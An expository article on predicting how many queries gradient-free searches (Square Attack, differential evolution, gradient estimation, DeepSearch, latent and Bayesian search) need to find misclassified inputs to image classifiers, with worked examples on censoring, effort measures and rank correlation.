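# Predicting how hard it is to find failure-inducing inputs to neural networks by search

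## Failures, searches and how effort is counted

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values, which a computer sets by training the network on examples. A network that performs well on average still gives wrong outputs on some inputs. Testers look for these inputs before anyone relies on the network, and often they can only use trial and error, running the network on one candidate after another and checking each output. The first failure may appear on the first try, or only after more than ten thousand. A forecast of how many tries it will take would help testers plan the work and, if a search finds no failures, judge whether it was long enough to mean anything. The forecast that takes the least effort would come from the network's design, which its makers know before they run it.

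### Networks, oracles and seeds

The usual test subject is an image classifier. Its input is an image represented as a list of d numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, scaled between 0 and 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528. The network computes a score for each of K possible classes and outputs the class with the highest score.

Inside the network, the numbers pass through a sequence of layers, each made up of units. In the simplest kind of layer, each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the result, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. A layer of 100 units that takes in a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 × 100 weights and 100 constants, so 78,500 parameters. Training changes the parameters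 but not the layout. Depth (the number of layers), width (units per layer), parameter count and input dimension d are structural measures, because anyone with the design can determine them without running the network.

Software testers use the term "oracle" for the rule that decides whether an output is wrong, and a failure-inducing input is one whose output is wrong by that rule. Somebody can work out the right answer for a payroll program by hand, but nobody has a rule that gives the right label for every possible photograph, since such a rule would make the network unnecessary. Test generators therefore make small changes to inputs whose labels people know and assume that the labels still hold, as *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) describes. This assumption gets weaker as the changes grow, because altering enough pixels turns an image of a 3 into an image of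 an 8, and the network is then right to output "8".

Other oracles don't need the label. In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a test reveals a fault in a single model if the prediction on the changed input differs from the prediction on the original. The paper treats such a flip as a sign of excessive sensitivity, not as proof of an error (the original prediction may have been wrong). It also tests models in pairs, where any disagreement on the same input counts. Dwyer (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, starts from a written requirement. The first half describes a kind of image, an image generator produces examples that fit the description, and the second half specifies the acceptable outputs. The choice of oracle determines which inputs count as failures, so the effort of finding one in the same network can differ between oracles.

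Most searches begin at a seed input x that the network correctly assigns to class y, and they may move only a limited distance from it. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, define the task as finding an image x̂ whose highest-scoring class is no longer y and whose distance from x is at most ε. Such an x̂ is an adversarial example, and ε is the perturbation budget. Testers usually measure the distance in one of two ways. The l∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 0.05 lets every value move by a twentieth of its range. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance, and a search can concentrate most of the allowed change in a few pixels. Raising ε adds candidates without removing any, so it never shrinks the set of failures. An effort figure is therefore hard to use without its ε.

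The effort a search takes also depends on what the tester can observe. In *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models*, Bhambri, Muku and colleagues (2019) define a query as sending one input to the model and noting the result. A tester who has the model's parameters can compute the whole gradient at once. The gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each input value, that shows how a small change to that value would change a score. A tester without the parameters can estimate the gradient from scores, but the naive method that Bhambri and colleagues describe takes two queries per input value, or 301,056 queries for one step on a 224-by-224 colour image.

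Scores are useful even without such an estimate. Andriushchenko and colleagues subtract the highest score among the other classes from the score of the correct class. The result is positive at the seed and falls below zero when the network fails, so their search keeps any change that lowers it. A number that a search tries to improve is called an objective function, or fitness. A search with access only to labels can't distinguish a change that almost worked from one that did nothing, because the label is the same in both cases. A gradient-free search uses scores or labels, not derivatives.

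### A failure on one input in a thousand

Search effort is the number of queries, or the time, that a search takes to find its first failure. The simplest search draws inputs independently at random. Let p be the share of possible inputs on which the network fails. The first draw uses one query, and with probability 1 − p it finds no failure and the search starts over. The mean effort M therefore satisfies M = 1 + (1 − p)M, so M = 1/p. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) gives the same formula for random selection with replacement, where the tester may draw the same input more than once. If the tester never repeats an input, the mean is slightly lower, but there are so many possible images that the difference is too small to measure.

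If p = 0.001, the mean effort is 1,000 tries. The chance that n tries all miss is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to one half at about n = 693, so the median effort is well below the mean. About 63% of searches succeed within 1,000 tries. One search in ten ends by about the 105th try, and one in a hundred takes more than 4,600. The standard deviation is almost as large as the mean, so a tester can learn very little about p from a single search, and even the average of 100 searches is uncertain by about 10%.

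Real searches learn from earlier queries, so no single p describes every try, and the arrangement of the failures matters as well as their number. In *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020) review 140 papers on testing ordinary software with evenly spread random inputs, a method based on the observation that failures tend to cluster. They distinguish the failure rate, which is p, from the failure pattern, which is the location and shape of the failing regions (blocks, strips or scattered points). Two programs with the same failure rate are equally hard for a blind random search, but a search that exploits what it found nearby may do much better on one of them. Huang and colleagues note that both properties are fixed before testing but unknown, and this is also true in the forecasting problem.

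### Measures that disagree about which network is harder

Suppose that on one network, the "even" network, a random try has a 0.001 chance of finding a failure from any seed. On another, the "split" network, half the seeds are easy, with a chance of 0.01 per try, and the other half are nearly immune, with a chance of 0.00001. Which network is harder to break depends on which of the usual measures is used.

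| Measure | Even network | Split network | Harder network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tries to first failure | 1,000 | 50,050 | Split |
| Median tries to first failure | 693 | about 523 | Even |
| Success within 100 tries | 10% | 32% | Even |
| Success within 10,000 tries | over 99.9% | 55% | Split |
| Tries per failure found, if each seed gets at most 100 | 1,000 | 257 | Even |

Immune seeds, which yield no failures, affect the mean much more than the median. The number of tries per failure is low for the split network because a tester who gives up after 100 tries wastes at most 100 on each immune seed.

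Published figures contain the same kind of conflict. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared several gradient-free searches on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with at most 10,000 queries per image, using classifiers that included ResNet-50 and VGG-16. A search named SignHunter failed on 0.1% of images with ResNet-50 and 0.3% with VGG-16, which makes VGG-16 the harder network. But its successful searches took 129 queries on average with ResNet-50 and 95 with VGG-16, which makes ResNet-50 harder. The median query counts, 39 for ResNet-50 and 43 for VGG-16, again make VGG-16 harder. These gaps are small, and the success rates differ by an image or two. The conflict is much wider for a search named Bandits under an l2 budget. It failed on 6.8% of images with ResNet-50 and 10.2% with VGG-16, yet its successful searches averaged 939 queries on ResNet-50 and only 511 on VGG-16.

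Time per failure also depends on how long each query takes. A search that needs 1,000 queries at one millisecond each takes one second, while one that needs 400 queries at five milliseconds each takes two. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) count evaluations in *COCO*, a platform for comparing optimisation algorithms, because processor time depends on the programming language, the coding style and the machine. This matters even more when network size is the predictor. Large networks generally take longer to run, so effort in seconds will tend to rise with size even if size doesn't affect how many queries it takes to find a failure.

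Some testers also keep searching after the first failure. In *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, Duan, Che and Yang (2026) let their search continue from a seed that has already failed. They report the number of failures found within a fixed number of changes and the share of seeds that yield at least one failure. A few fragile seeds can raise the number of failures without changing the share much. Neither figure measures the time to a first failure.

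### Searches that come back empty

A run is censored if the search reaches its limit on tries without finding a failure. The effort needed to find one then exceeds the limit by an unknown amount. If each try has probability p = 0.001 of finding a failure and the limit is 1,000 tries, about 37% of runs are censored. The true mean is 1,000 tries, but the tester gets an average of 418 by leaving out the censored runs, or 632 by counting each of them as 1,000.

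The distortion gets worse as failures get rarer. With p = 0.0001 and the same allowance, the successful runs average 492 tries. The network is ten times harder to break, but the average has risen by only 18%, because it includes only the runs that found a failure within the allowance.

Researchers who develop search methods know about this problem and have worked around it in various ways. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives its main results for successful searches, then adds figures that count each failed search as 10,000 queries. The median is then 10,000 whenever fewer than half the searches succeed, however few queries the successful ones needed. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) notes that averaging over successes makes methods with a low success rate look better than they are, and adds the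 area under the curve of success rate against queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues' own results show that the effect can reverse the ranking of two methods. On the network Inception v3 under the l2 budget, the search method SimBA averaged 651 queries per success and Square Attack 1,100, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images where all the compared searches succeeded, SimBA needed 647 queries and Square Attack 352.

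Hansen and colleagues use a better average. They divide the total number of evaluations, including those in failed runs, by the number of successes. In the example with p = 0.001, a run takes 632 tries on average and succeeds 63.2% of the time, so this average is exactly 1,000, or 1/p. If every failed search used its full 10,000 queries, Bandits needed about 1,670 queries per success on ResNet-50 and about 1,650 on VGG-16, so the almost twofold gap between the two networks nearly disappears.

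This average treats different images as repetitions of one problem, and Hansen and colleagues caution that one much harder instance will dominate it. It also requires at least one success. Even a few successes are weak evidence of a difference, since four successes in 15 runs do not differ significantly from none in 15 at the 5% level.

Medical statisticians faced the same problem with patients who were still alive when a study ended. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) explains that both shortcuts fail because counting a censored case as an event understates survival, and dropping it discards the time the case is known to have survived. The Kaplan–Meier estimator avoids both errors. Each time a search finds a failure, the estimator takes the fraction of searches still running that did not find one at that moment, and it multiplies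 these fractions together over time. A censored search counts as still running until it stops.

Testers of ordinary software have adopted this approach. *Magma* (2020), a benchmark for programs that hunt for bugs by feeding software mutated inputs, repeats each trial ten times and uses the estimator to give the probability that a bug is still undiscovered after 24 hours or seven days. *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (2023) reports the restricted mean survival time, which is the average time a bug goes undiscovered, counting at most 72 hours per trial. It also uses the log-rank test to check whether two survival curves differ by more than chance would explain. The 632 tries in the earlier example are also a restricted mean. The figure is the correct average number of tries for a search that stops at 1,000, and it is misleading only if read as the average needed to find a failure with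 no limit.

### Fixed allowance and fixed target

Several of these disagreements stem from a choice of experimental design. A tester can fix the effort allowed and record how far each search gets, or fix the target and record the effort needed to reach it. For failure searches, the first design gives a success rate and the second gives the number of queries to the first failure. *VPP-ART* (2021) matches measures from software testing to the two designs. The P-measure (the chance of at least one failure) and the E-measure (the expected number of failures) suit a set number of tests, while the F-measure (the number of tests until the first failure) suits testing that stops at the first failure.

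Hansen and colleagues favour the fixed target because it supports statements such as "seven times faster". A gap between two success rates can't be interpreted this way, since nobody knows in advance how much harder the remaining seeds are. Success rates also depend on the query limit, and *Back in Black* (2021) argues that it is a fallacy to directly compare rates from papers with different threat models. In practice, fixed allowances are easier to budget for, and fixed targets need censoring methods because some searches never reach the target.

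Both designs remain in use. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) list them in their survey, *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, and ask for the unit of effort, the total budget, the stopping condition and the number of independent runs. A forecast of effort should state the same things. The ranking of the even and split networks reverses between a budget of 100 tries and one of 10,000, so a forecast that ranks them correctly at the smaller budget is wrong at the larger one.

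### Scoring a forecast

One way to test the claim that deeper networks are harder to break is to rank a set of networks by depth and again by measured effort, then compare the two orders. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well they agree as ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of networks and d is the difference between a network's two ranks. It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Ranks are useful here because effort can vary by factors of a thousand, and one extreme network would dominate an ordinary correlation. However, ranks ignore how far a forecast is from the measured effort. A forecast of 100 queries for a network that takes 100,000 can still get a perfect score if the order is right, but a tester who has to book computing time needs the magnitude as well.

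The check is most informative on networks that weren't used to build the forecast, because anyone who tries enough measures on the same few networks will find one that fits. If someone tries ten unrelated measures on five networks, there is about a 15% chance that at least one of them puts the five in perfect order, forwards or backwards.

Five networks are a small sample even for testing a single measure chosen in advance. They can be ranked in 120 different orders, all equally likely if the measure has no bearing on effort. One order matches the measured effort exactly and one reverses it, so the probability of a perfect correlation in either direction is 2/120, or about 0.017. That passes a two-sided test at the customary 5% level. If two neighbouring networks in the perfect order swap places, the sum of squared rank differences is 2 and the rank correlation ρ is 0.9. Four orders have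 this score and one has a higher score. Including their reversals, that makes 10 of the 120 orders, a probability of about 0.083. No score lies between 0.9 and 1, so with five networks only a perfect order or its exact reverse reaches the 5% level. With four networks, even a perfect order does not reach it. With ten, a correlation of about 0.65 is enough.

If anything, these calculations overstate the evidence, because they treat the networks as independent. Five sizes of one architecture, trained by one team on one set of images, share most of what might make them easy or hard to break. Measured effort is also an average over a limited number of seeds and runs, so two networks whose true efforts are close may be ranked in the wrong order by chance.

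The question is whether measures of a network's size, architecture or structure can correctly rank unseen networks by the effort a gradient-free search needs to find failures. One view is that they can, because a network's design affects how many failures it has and how a search reaches them. A rival view is that effort depends on the geometry of the trained function, above all on the distance from each input to the nearest failure, which can differ between networks of identical design. The most sceptical view is that only pilot searches, which are short trial runs on the network itself, give reliable information about how long the full search will take.

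## How gradient-free search finds a failure

A search that draws every input independently needs 1/p queries on average, where p is the share of inputs that fail, so no other feature of the network affects that average. Practical searches do better by using the result of each query to choose the next, but other features of the network can then slow them down. The scores may be flat, so comparing nearby inputs gives no direction. There may be many local optima, which are non-failing inputs that no small change improves. The input may have many dimensions, which leaves more directions to try. Or the decision boundary, where two classes tie for the highest score, may be far from the seed. Only the input dimension is specified in the network's design. The other three are features of the trained function, so a structural measure can predict them only if the design indirectly affects them.

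### Random search with squares

Random search dates from 1963, when Rastrigin proposed changing the current point at random and keeping the change only if it improves the objective. Square Attack, the version that Andriushchenko and colleagues designed for image classifiers, tries to lower the margin, the correct class's lead over its closest rival. Under an l∞ budget of ε it runs as follows:

1. Cover the seed image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each colour channel of each stripe up or down by ε at random.
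2. Pick a square at a random position, with a side length from a fixed schedule.
3. Inside the square, set each colour channel to its seed values plus ε or minus ε, with one random sign for the whole channel.
4. Run the network. Keep the square if the margin fell, and otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the margin is below zero or the queries run out.

Nearly every value is therefore at the limit of the budget from the first query, so the search only has to find a good pattern of pluses and minuses. On a 224-by-224 image, the squares are 50 pixels wide at first and 3 pixels wide after 8,000 queries.

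The square shape suits convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image, and a change to the image can shift the filter's output most where the changed pixels cover the whole grid. If the filter is 3 by 3 and the search may change 36 pixels, a 6-by-6 square fully covers the filter in 16 positions, a 4-by-9 rectangle in 14 and a 3-by-12 strip in 10.

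Andriushchenko and colleagues measured how the shape of the proposed change affects the number of queries needed on ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05. A version of the search that changed scattered pixels, each with its own random sign, needed 401 queries on average. Squares with independent signs needed 153, and squares with one sign per colour channel needed 73. Every version broke every image, so the averages aren't distorted by searches that stopped before finding a failure. The number of queries varied more than fivefold with the shape of the proposed change, even though the network and its failures were the same.

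Flat scores would remove the advantage, because the search rejects any square that leaves the margin unchanged. The search can also get stuck in local optima, because it never accepts a worse margin and so can't make a change that helps only in combination with a later one. The usual remedy is to restart. On two networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, both trained to resist small changes, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran 50 restarts with 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries for one image. When the boundary is distant, more squares have to succeed before the margin reaches zero, but on one of the ImageNet networks, the stripes alone caused at least half the images to be misclassified.

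The effect of input dimension shows up in a convergence bound for a variant of the method that draws every sign independently. If g is the objective, assumed smooth, and the search takes T steps, then

min E‖∇g‖ ≤ (2 / (γ C̃ √T)) · (g(start) − E g(end) + γ²CL/2).

The left side is the smallest expected slope along the path, γ scales the step size, L limits how fast the slope can change, and C limits the squared length of a step. C̃ measures how well a random step lines up with any given direction. For a square of side h in an image with c colour channels, C̃ = √2·cεh²/d. If the squares keep their size while the image grows, C̃ shrinks as 1/d, and T has to grow as d² to keep the same guarantee. If the squares grow with the image and γ is at its best value, T has to grow in proportion to d. In both cases, the bound is a weak basis for a forecast because it is an upper limit, ignores the perturbation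 budget, and concerns reaching a place where the slope is small, which may not be a failure.

### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates. In each generation, it selects parents by fitness, varies them to produce offspring, and then selects survivors by fitness. Differential evolution is an evolutionary search whose step sizes depend on how spread out the population is. For each candidate x, it picks three others, a, b and c, and forms a mutant v = a + F(b − c), where F is a fixed factor such as 0.5. Crossover then builds a trial candidate by taking some coordinates from v and the rest from x. The trial replaces x if its fitness is at least as good.

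Here is one generation on a toy problem. A candidate consists of changes u₁ and u₂ to two pixel values, measured as fractions of the budget. The network's margin is 0.9 − 0.7u₁ − 0.4u₂. The population has four candidates, and F = 0.5.

| Candidate x | Margin | a, b, c | Mutant v | Trial after crossover | Trial margin | Survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: (0.2, 0.1) | 0.72 | 4, 2, 3 | (0.9, 0.35) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.23 | Trial |
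| 2: (0.6, −0.2) | 0.56 | 1, 4, 3 | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.40 | Trial |
| 3: (−0.4, 0.5) | 0.98 | 2, 1, 4 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.75 | Trial |
| 4: (0.4, 0.7) | 0.34 | 2, 3, 1 | (0.3, 0.0) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.41 | Candidate 4 |

For candidate 1, b − c is (0.6, −0.2) − (−0.4, 0.5) = (1.0, −0.7). Adding half of this to candidate 4 gives the mutant (0.9, 0.35), and crossover keeps only its first value. The generation uses four queries and lowers the best margin from 0.34 to 0.23. Suppose that in the next generation, a, b and c for candidate 4 are the new candidates 1, 2 and 3. The mutant is then (0.95, 0.45). If crossover again keeps only the first value, the trial is (0.95, 0.7), which has a margin of −0.045 and is therefore a failure. The search finds it on the twelfth query, counting the four that scored the initial population.

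The step size adapts without a schedule because b − c is large while the candidates are scattered and small once they have gathered. The same mechanism can trap the search at a local optimum, since candidates that have gathered there produce only small steps and nothing in the basic loop spreads them out again. Where scores are flat, every trial ties and the population drifts.

In differential evolution without crossover, every mutant is a combination of existing candidates, apart from clipping at the limits, so a population of N can explore at most N − 1 independent directions however many pixels the image has. One Pixel Attack, an early use of differential evolution against image classifiers, omits crossover, as Dong and colleagues record. It can do so because its candidates are short. To change a single pixel, the search has to find only five numbers, which encode the pixel's position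 and colour, whatever the size of the image. The d that slows this search is therefore the dimension of its encoding, not the input dimension of the network. The short encoding also excludes most failures, so the search may find none from seeds where another method easily finds one.

Later methods in the survey mostly try to cope with larger encodings and less feedback. GenAttack, a genetic algorithm, reduces the dimension of its perturbations and uses class probabilities. Others use covariance adaptation, in which the search learns from its successful steps which directions to favour. Dong and colleagues describe a broad shift from searches that use scores to searches that use only labels, such as EvoIBA and SparseEvo. EvoIBA looks for the smallest change, in l2 distance, that still produces a wrong label, and SparseEvo looks for the fewest altered pixels. In both methods, a candidate that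 doesn't fail has no useful fitness, so the search takes inputs that already fail and moves them closer to the seed. Search effort is then the number of queries needed to bring a failure within the perturbation budget, and it depends directly on the boundary's distance from the seed.

The same survey also covers evolutionary search beyond images, including work on substituted words, altered malware files, edited graphs, prompts for language models and the behaviour of AI agents. In these cases, the candidates are discrete or the output has no usable derivative. Evaluating one candidate may require a call to a second model that judges the output, or a whole run of an agent in its environment, so a query can take far more computation than one pass through an image classifier. The objective can also differ. *DeepEvolution* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2019) evolved image transformations whose fitness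 was neuron coverage, the share of units that the tests activate above a threshold.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

Natural evolution strategies keep no lasting population. They use a batch of random queries to estimate the gradient, take one step along the estimate, and start a new batch. If f is the objective at input x, the estimate from n mirrored pairs of queries is

ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ,

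where each uᵢ is a list of d random draws from a standard normal distribution and σ sets how far from x the queries go. A direction that raises the objective gets a positive weight and its mirror image a negative one, so the average leans towards the true gradient.

How closely the estimate aligns with the gradient depends on the input dimension d. If f is close to linear near x, with gradient g, each pair contributes (g·uᵢ)uᵢ, which equals g on average but also contains random movement in all the other directions. With n pairs, the expected squared length of this noise is ‖g‖²(d + 1)/n, so the noise is larger than the signal until n reaches about d. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient, which is 1 when they point the same way, is roughly √(n/(n + d + 1)). With 50 pairs, it is about 0.13 for a 32-by-32 colour image (d = 3,072) and 0.018 for a 224-by-224 one. Reaching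 0.5 for the larger image would take about 50,000 pairs, or 100,000 queries, for a single step.

A search can make progress with poor estimates. *DeepSearch* (Zhang, Pal Chowdhury and Christakis, 2019) tested such a method on ImageNet, with 100 queries per step and a limit of 10,000 per image. The method found failures for 90.3% of the images, and its successful runs averaged 2,300 queries, or 23 steps. The naive method, which uses two queries per input value, needs more than a hundred times that many for a single step. Higher dimension does increase the number of queries needed, but many steps with poor estimates use far fewer queries than a few accurate steps. The Bandits search reduces the number further by reusing information from earlier steps and assuming that neighbouring pixels have similar derivatives.

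Gradient estimation depends heavily on the slopes near the current input. If the scores are flat within a distance of about σ, all the differences are zero and so is the estimate. A larger σ reaches past small flat patches and averages out minor local optima, but it also makes the estimated direction less precise. Some networks have tiny or misleading slopes even though failures exist within the budget, which researchers call gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an MNIST network of this kind under an l2 budget of 2.5, with 10,000 queries per image. The network still classified 32.4% of the images correctly after the search by Bandits, but only 2.4% after Square Attack, which compares whole squares without estimating a slope.

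Gradient-free search can still fail, however. SignHunter found no failure for 94.9% of inputs to the same network, so a tester with only that result would have called the network robust. It missed failures because, under an l2 budget, it tries only the corners of a small cube inside the allowed region.

### Treating the network as linear

Fuzzing means feeding a system mutated inputs and watching for failures. Blind fuzzing of a classifier may find nothing after a huge number of queries, so Zhang and colleagues' DeepSearch uses the scores as feedback. It treats the network as linear within the perturbation budget. In a linear function, increasing an input value either raises or lowers the score, regardless of the other values. The search can therefore move one value to its limit, check whether the margin falls, choose the limit that gives the lower margin, and go on to the next value. It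 then combines these choices in one input. If the function is linear, that input has the lowest margin in the allowed region.

The toy problem from the previous example is linear, with a margin of 0.9 at the seed. Raising u₁ alone to its limit gives 0.2, and raising u₂ alone gives 0.5. Both changes help, so the search combines them as (1, 1) and gets −0.2, a failure after three mutated inputs instead of twelve queries. If the margin also includes the term u₁u₂, each change alone has the same effect as before, but together they give 0.8, barely better than the seed. Real networks contain such interactions, and the stronger they are, the less one pass of the search achieves. DeepSearch handles them by repeating the pass from the new input. On networks with many classes, it starts each pass by picking the rival class whose score is closest to that of the original class.

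A pass over d values takes at least d queries. To use fewer, the search moves whole blocks of neighbouring pixels together and splits the blocks only if it finds no failure. Blocks of 4 by 4 pixels turn the 3,072 values of a small colour image into 192 groups. Zhang and colleagues compared block sizes on networks trained on SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Moving these blocks instead of single values cut the average number of queries from 742 to 229 on SVHN and from 462 to 247 on CIFAR-10, and every search succeeded. The median with blocks was 196 queries on both datasets, about one pass over the 192 groups.

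On ImageNet, starting with 32-by-32 blocks, the median was again 196 queries and the average 561. The images have dozens of times as many values, but the average was little more than twice as high. The networks, datasets and query limits also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dimension, but it shows that d is not a direct guide to how many queries a search with blocks will need.

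Training made a much larger difference. For both SVHN and CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues searched two networks of the same architecture, a wide ResNet. One had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training, which includes failure-inducing inputs among the training examples and usually moves the boundary away from the data. With adversarial training, the average for successful searches rose from 229 to 1,808 queries on SVHN and from 247 to 963 on CIFAR-10. These averages understate the change because they leave out failed searches, which made up 16.9% of searches on the adversarially trained SVHN network and 52.3% on the CIFAR-10 one. If each failed search used its full 20,000 queries, the adversarially trained networks required about 5,900 queries per success on SVHN and 22,900 on CIFAR-10, or 26 and 93 times as many as the ordinary networks. On that assumption, the adversarially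 trained CIFAR-10 network was harder to search than the SVHN one, even though its successful searches took fewer queries on average.

The comparison is imperfect because DeepSearch used a different objective on the hardened networks, one that only lowers the score of the correct class. But Parsimonious, an unrelated search in the same tests, also needed more queries on the hardened networks, rising from 337 to 2,174 on SVHN. Depth, width and parameter count are the same within each pair of networks, so nobody could have predicted the gap from them.

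### Searching among plausible images

All the methods so far change pixels directly, but most arrangements of pixels look like static, and a failure on static may not interest anyone. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) therefore searches among images that a generative model can produce. The model is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on example images. The encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called a latent vector, and the decoder turns a latent vector back into an image. The search encodes a seed, changes the latent vector, decodes the result and runs the classifier on it. Averaging the pixels of two digit images superimposes them, but decoding the average of their latent vectors tends to produce an intermediate digit.

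The main gain from latent search is that the images stay recognisable. It doesn't necessarily reduce dimension, though people often present it that way. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and the latent vectors in this work have 400 numbers, but Kang, Feldt and Yoo also try an autoencoder with 800 in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, an extended version of the study.

The extended study uses two procedures, hill climbing and a genetic algorithm. Hill climbing adds a random number to one latent coordinate, keeps the change if the fitness improves, and moves on to the next coordinate. The genetic algorithm looks for images on which the classifier changes its label. It creates a population by adding random noise to the seed's latent vector, keeps the ten fittest candidates, combines pairs of them, adds more noise, and resets some coordinates to their seed values. It minimizes a fitness that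 equals the candidate's latent distance to the seed if the label changes and is infinite otherwise.

This fitness function is flat until the first failure, so before then selection cannot favour one candidate over another. A more sensitive score, such as the margin, would remove this problem without any change to the network. The problem may matter less than it seems, though, because the initial population is already scattered widely. Standard normal noise in 400 coordinates has a typical length of 20, about that of a randomly drawn latent vector. The search may well find a changed label early and spend most of its queries moving back towards the seed. How long that takes depends on the distance to the boundary in latent space, which varies with the pair of classes. For example, it is easier to draw a 4 that looks like a 9 than a 3 that looks like a 4.

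When a search produces plausible images, it can be hard to tell whether the classifier has failed. Kang and colleagues asked people how strongly each image resembled its original class and the class on the other side of the boundary. The respondents found images from the latent search more ambiguous than images from two gradient-based methods that alter pixels. The effect was small to medium, and the researchers take it as evidence that the search stays close to realistic images. But if people can't tell whether a digit is a 7 or a 9, a classifier that changes its answer hasn't clearly made a mistake, and the query count then measures the effort of finding an ambiguous image. Each query also requires running the decoder. For ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, Kang and colleagues used a pretrained model because training one of that type can take up to 99 gigabytes of graphics memory.

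### Bayesian-guided search

The methods above keep good candidates and discard the rest, whereas Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the results so far. The model predicts the objective at an untried point as a mean μ with an uncertainty σ. The search can then query the point with the highest μ + σ, which favours points where the predicted objective is high or little is known. For example, it would choose a candidate with μ = −0.4 and σ = 0.5 over one with μ = −0.2 and σ = 0.1, because the sums are 0.1 and −0.1. The approach works best with few dimensions, because a handful of results provides very little information about a space with thousands.

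BayesWarp, the 2026 method of Duan and colleagues, keeps the dimension low in two steps. First it computes a saliency map, which ranks pixels by their influence on the classifier's output, and confines the search to boxes around the most influential ones. This step uses gradients, but the search inside the boxes does not. Then it lays a coarse grid over the region (one cell for MNIST, 2-by-2 for CIFAR-10 and 4-by-4 for ImageNet) and searches for how much to brighten or darken each cell. At each iteration, it compares 32 candidate changes by μ + σ, runs the network on the best one and updates the model. If the objective hardly improves, it adds random noise.

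Duan and colleagues describe the objective as an adaptive balance between two aims. It is λt − (1 − λ)o, where t is the network's confidence in a chosen wrong class, o is its confidence in the original class, and λ = t/(t + o). Substituting λ gives (t² − o²)/(t + o), which simplifies to t − o. The search therefore tries to increase the difference between the two confidences, much as Square Attack lowers a margin. Both methods work poorly when the scores are flat, as when the network is almost certain of the original class and t and o barely change.

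The study ran the method on six networks, with 100 seeds per dataset and 10,000 changes per seed. The table shows results for the variant using SmoothGrad saliency maps. Time per failure is the total running time divided by the number of failures found, so it doesn't measure the time to a first failure. The last column compares each network's total running time (failures multiplied by time per failure) with that of LeNet-4.

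| Network | Dataset | Seeds with a failure | Failures found | Time per failure | Relative running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 | MNIST | 47% | 3,190 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 49% | 3,829 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 4,752 | 0.31 | 1.6 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 5,265 | 0.32 | 1.8 |
| VGG19 | ImageNet | 100% | 5,754 | 1.77 | 11.0 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 100% | 5,604 | 1.97 | 11.9 |

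BayesWarp took less time per failure than the rival methods in the study on most of the networks. On VGG16, the rivals' times per failure were 0.66 and 0.83. On ResNet50, one rival was slightly faster than BayesWarp, at 1.87.

The same number of changes produced more failures on the two ImageNet networks than on any other network in the table. Finding failures on them still took about six times as long as on the others, because the same number of changes took 11 to 12 times as long to run as on LeNet-4.

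For the MNIST networks, the search found no failure on about half the seeds. Duan and colleagues suggest that these networks classify with more confidence and have fewer competing classes near each seed. Another possible explanation is the search's encoding. Its grid had only one cell, so apart from adding noise, the search could only make the whole region brighter or darker. A network may still classify many digits correctly after that change, even if it would fail on a less uniform change of the same size.

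## The view that structure forecasts effort

If structural measures were enough to rank networks by search effort, a tester could plan the work without querying the networks. Researchers have tried for decades to estimate from an ordinary program's code how hard it will be to test. Complexity theory adds a second argument, because deciding whether a network has any failure becomes very hard as networks grow, at least in the worst case.

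### Testability and its three steps

Testability is how easily tests of a program reveal its faults. *Evidence Based Software Testability Measurement* (Guglielmo, 2022) divides the published definitions into those about the effort of testing and those about the chance that tests expose a fault. In the first group, for example, a 1990 IEEE standard refers to the attributes of software that affect the effort needed to validate it. In the second, Bertolino and colleagues define testability as the probability that a program fails a test, given that the program is faulty and given an oracle and a distribution of inputs. This is close to the failure rate p, except that it assumes the program has a fault.

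The software researcher Voas divided that probability into three steps. The input must make the program execute the faulty code, the fault must infect the program's state by leaving a wrong value in memory, and the wrong value must propagate to the output. Suppose a shop's billing program should charge import duty of 20% with a minimum of 10 euros, but the programmer forgot the minimum. The program executes the faulty line only for orders from abroad, which are one in ten. The duty is wrong only if the goods cost less than 50 euros, as they do in 40% of those orders. The error reaches the bill only if the customer pays the duty instead of the shop, which happens half the time. The chance that a random order reveals the fault is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02, so a random search needs 50 orders on average to find it.

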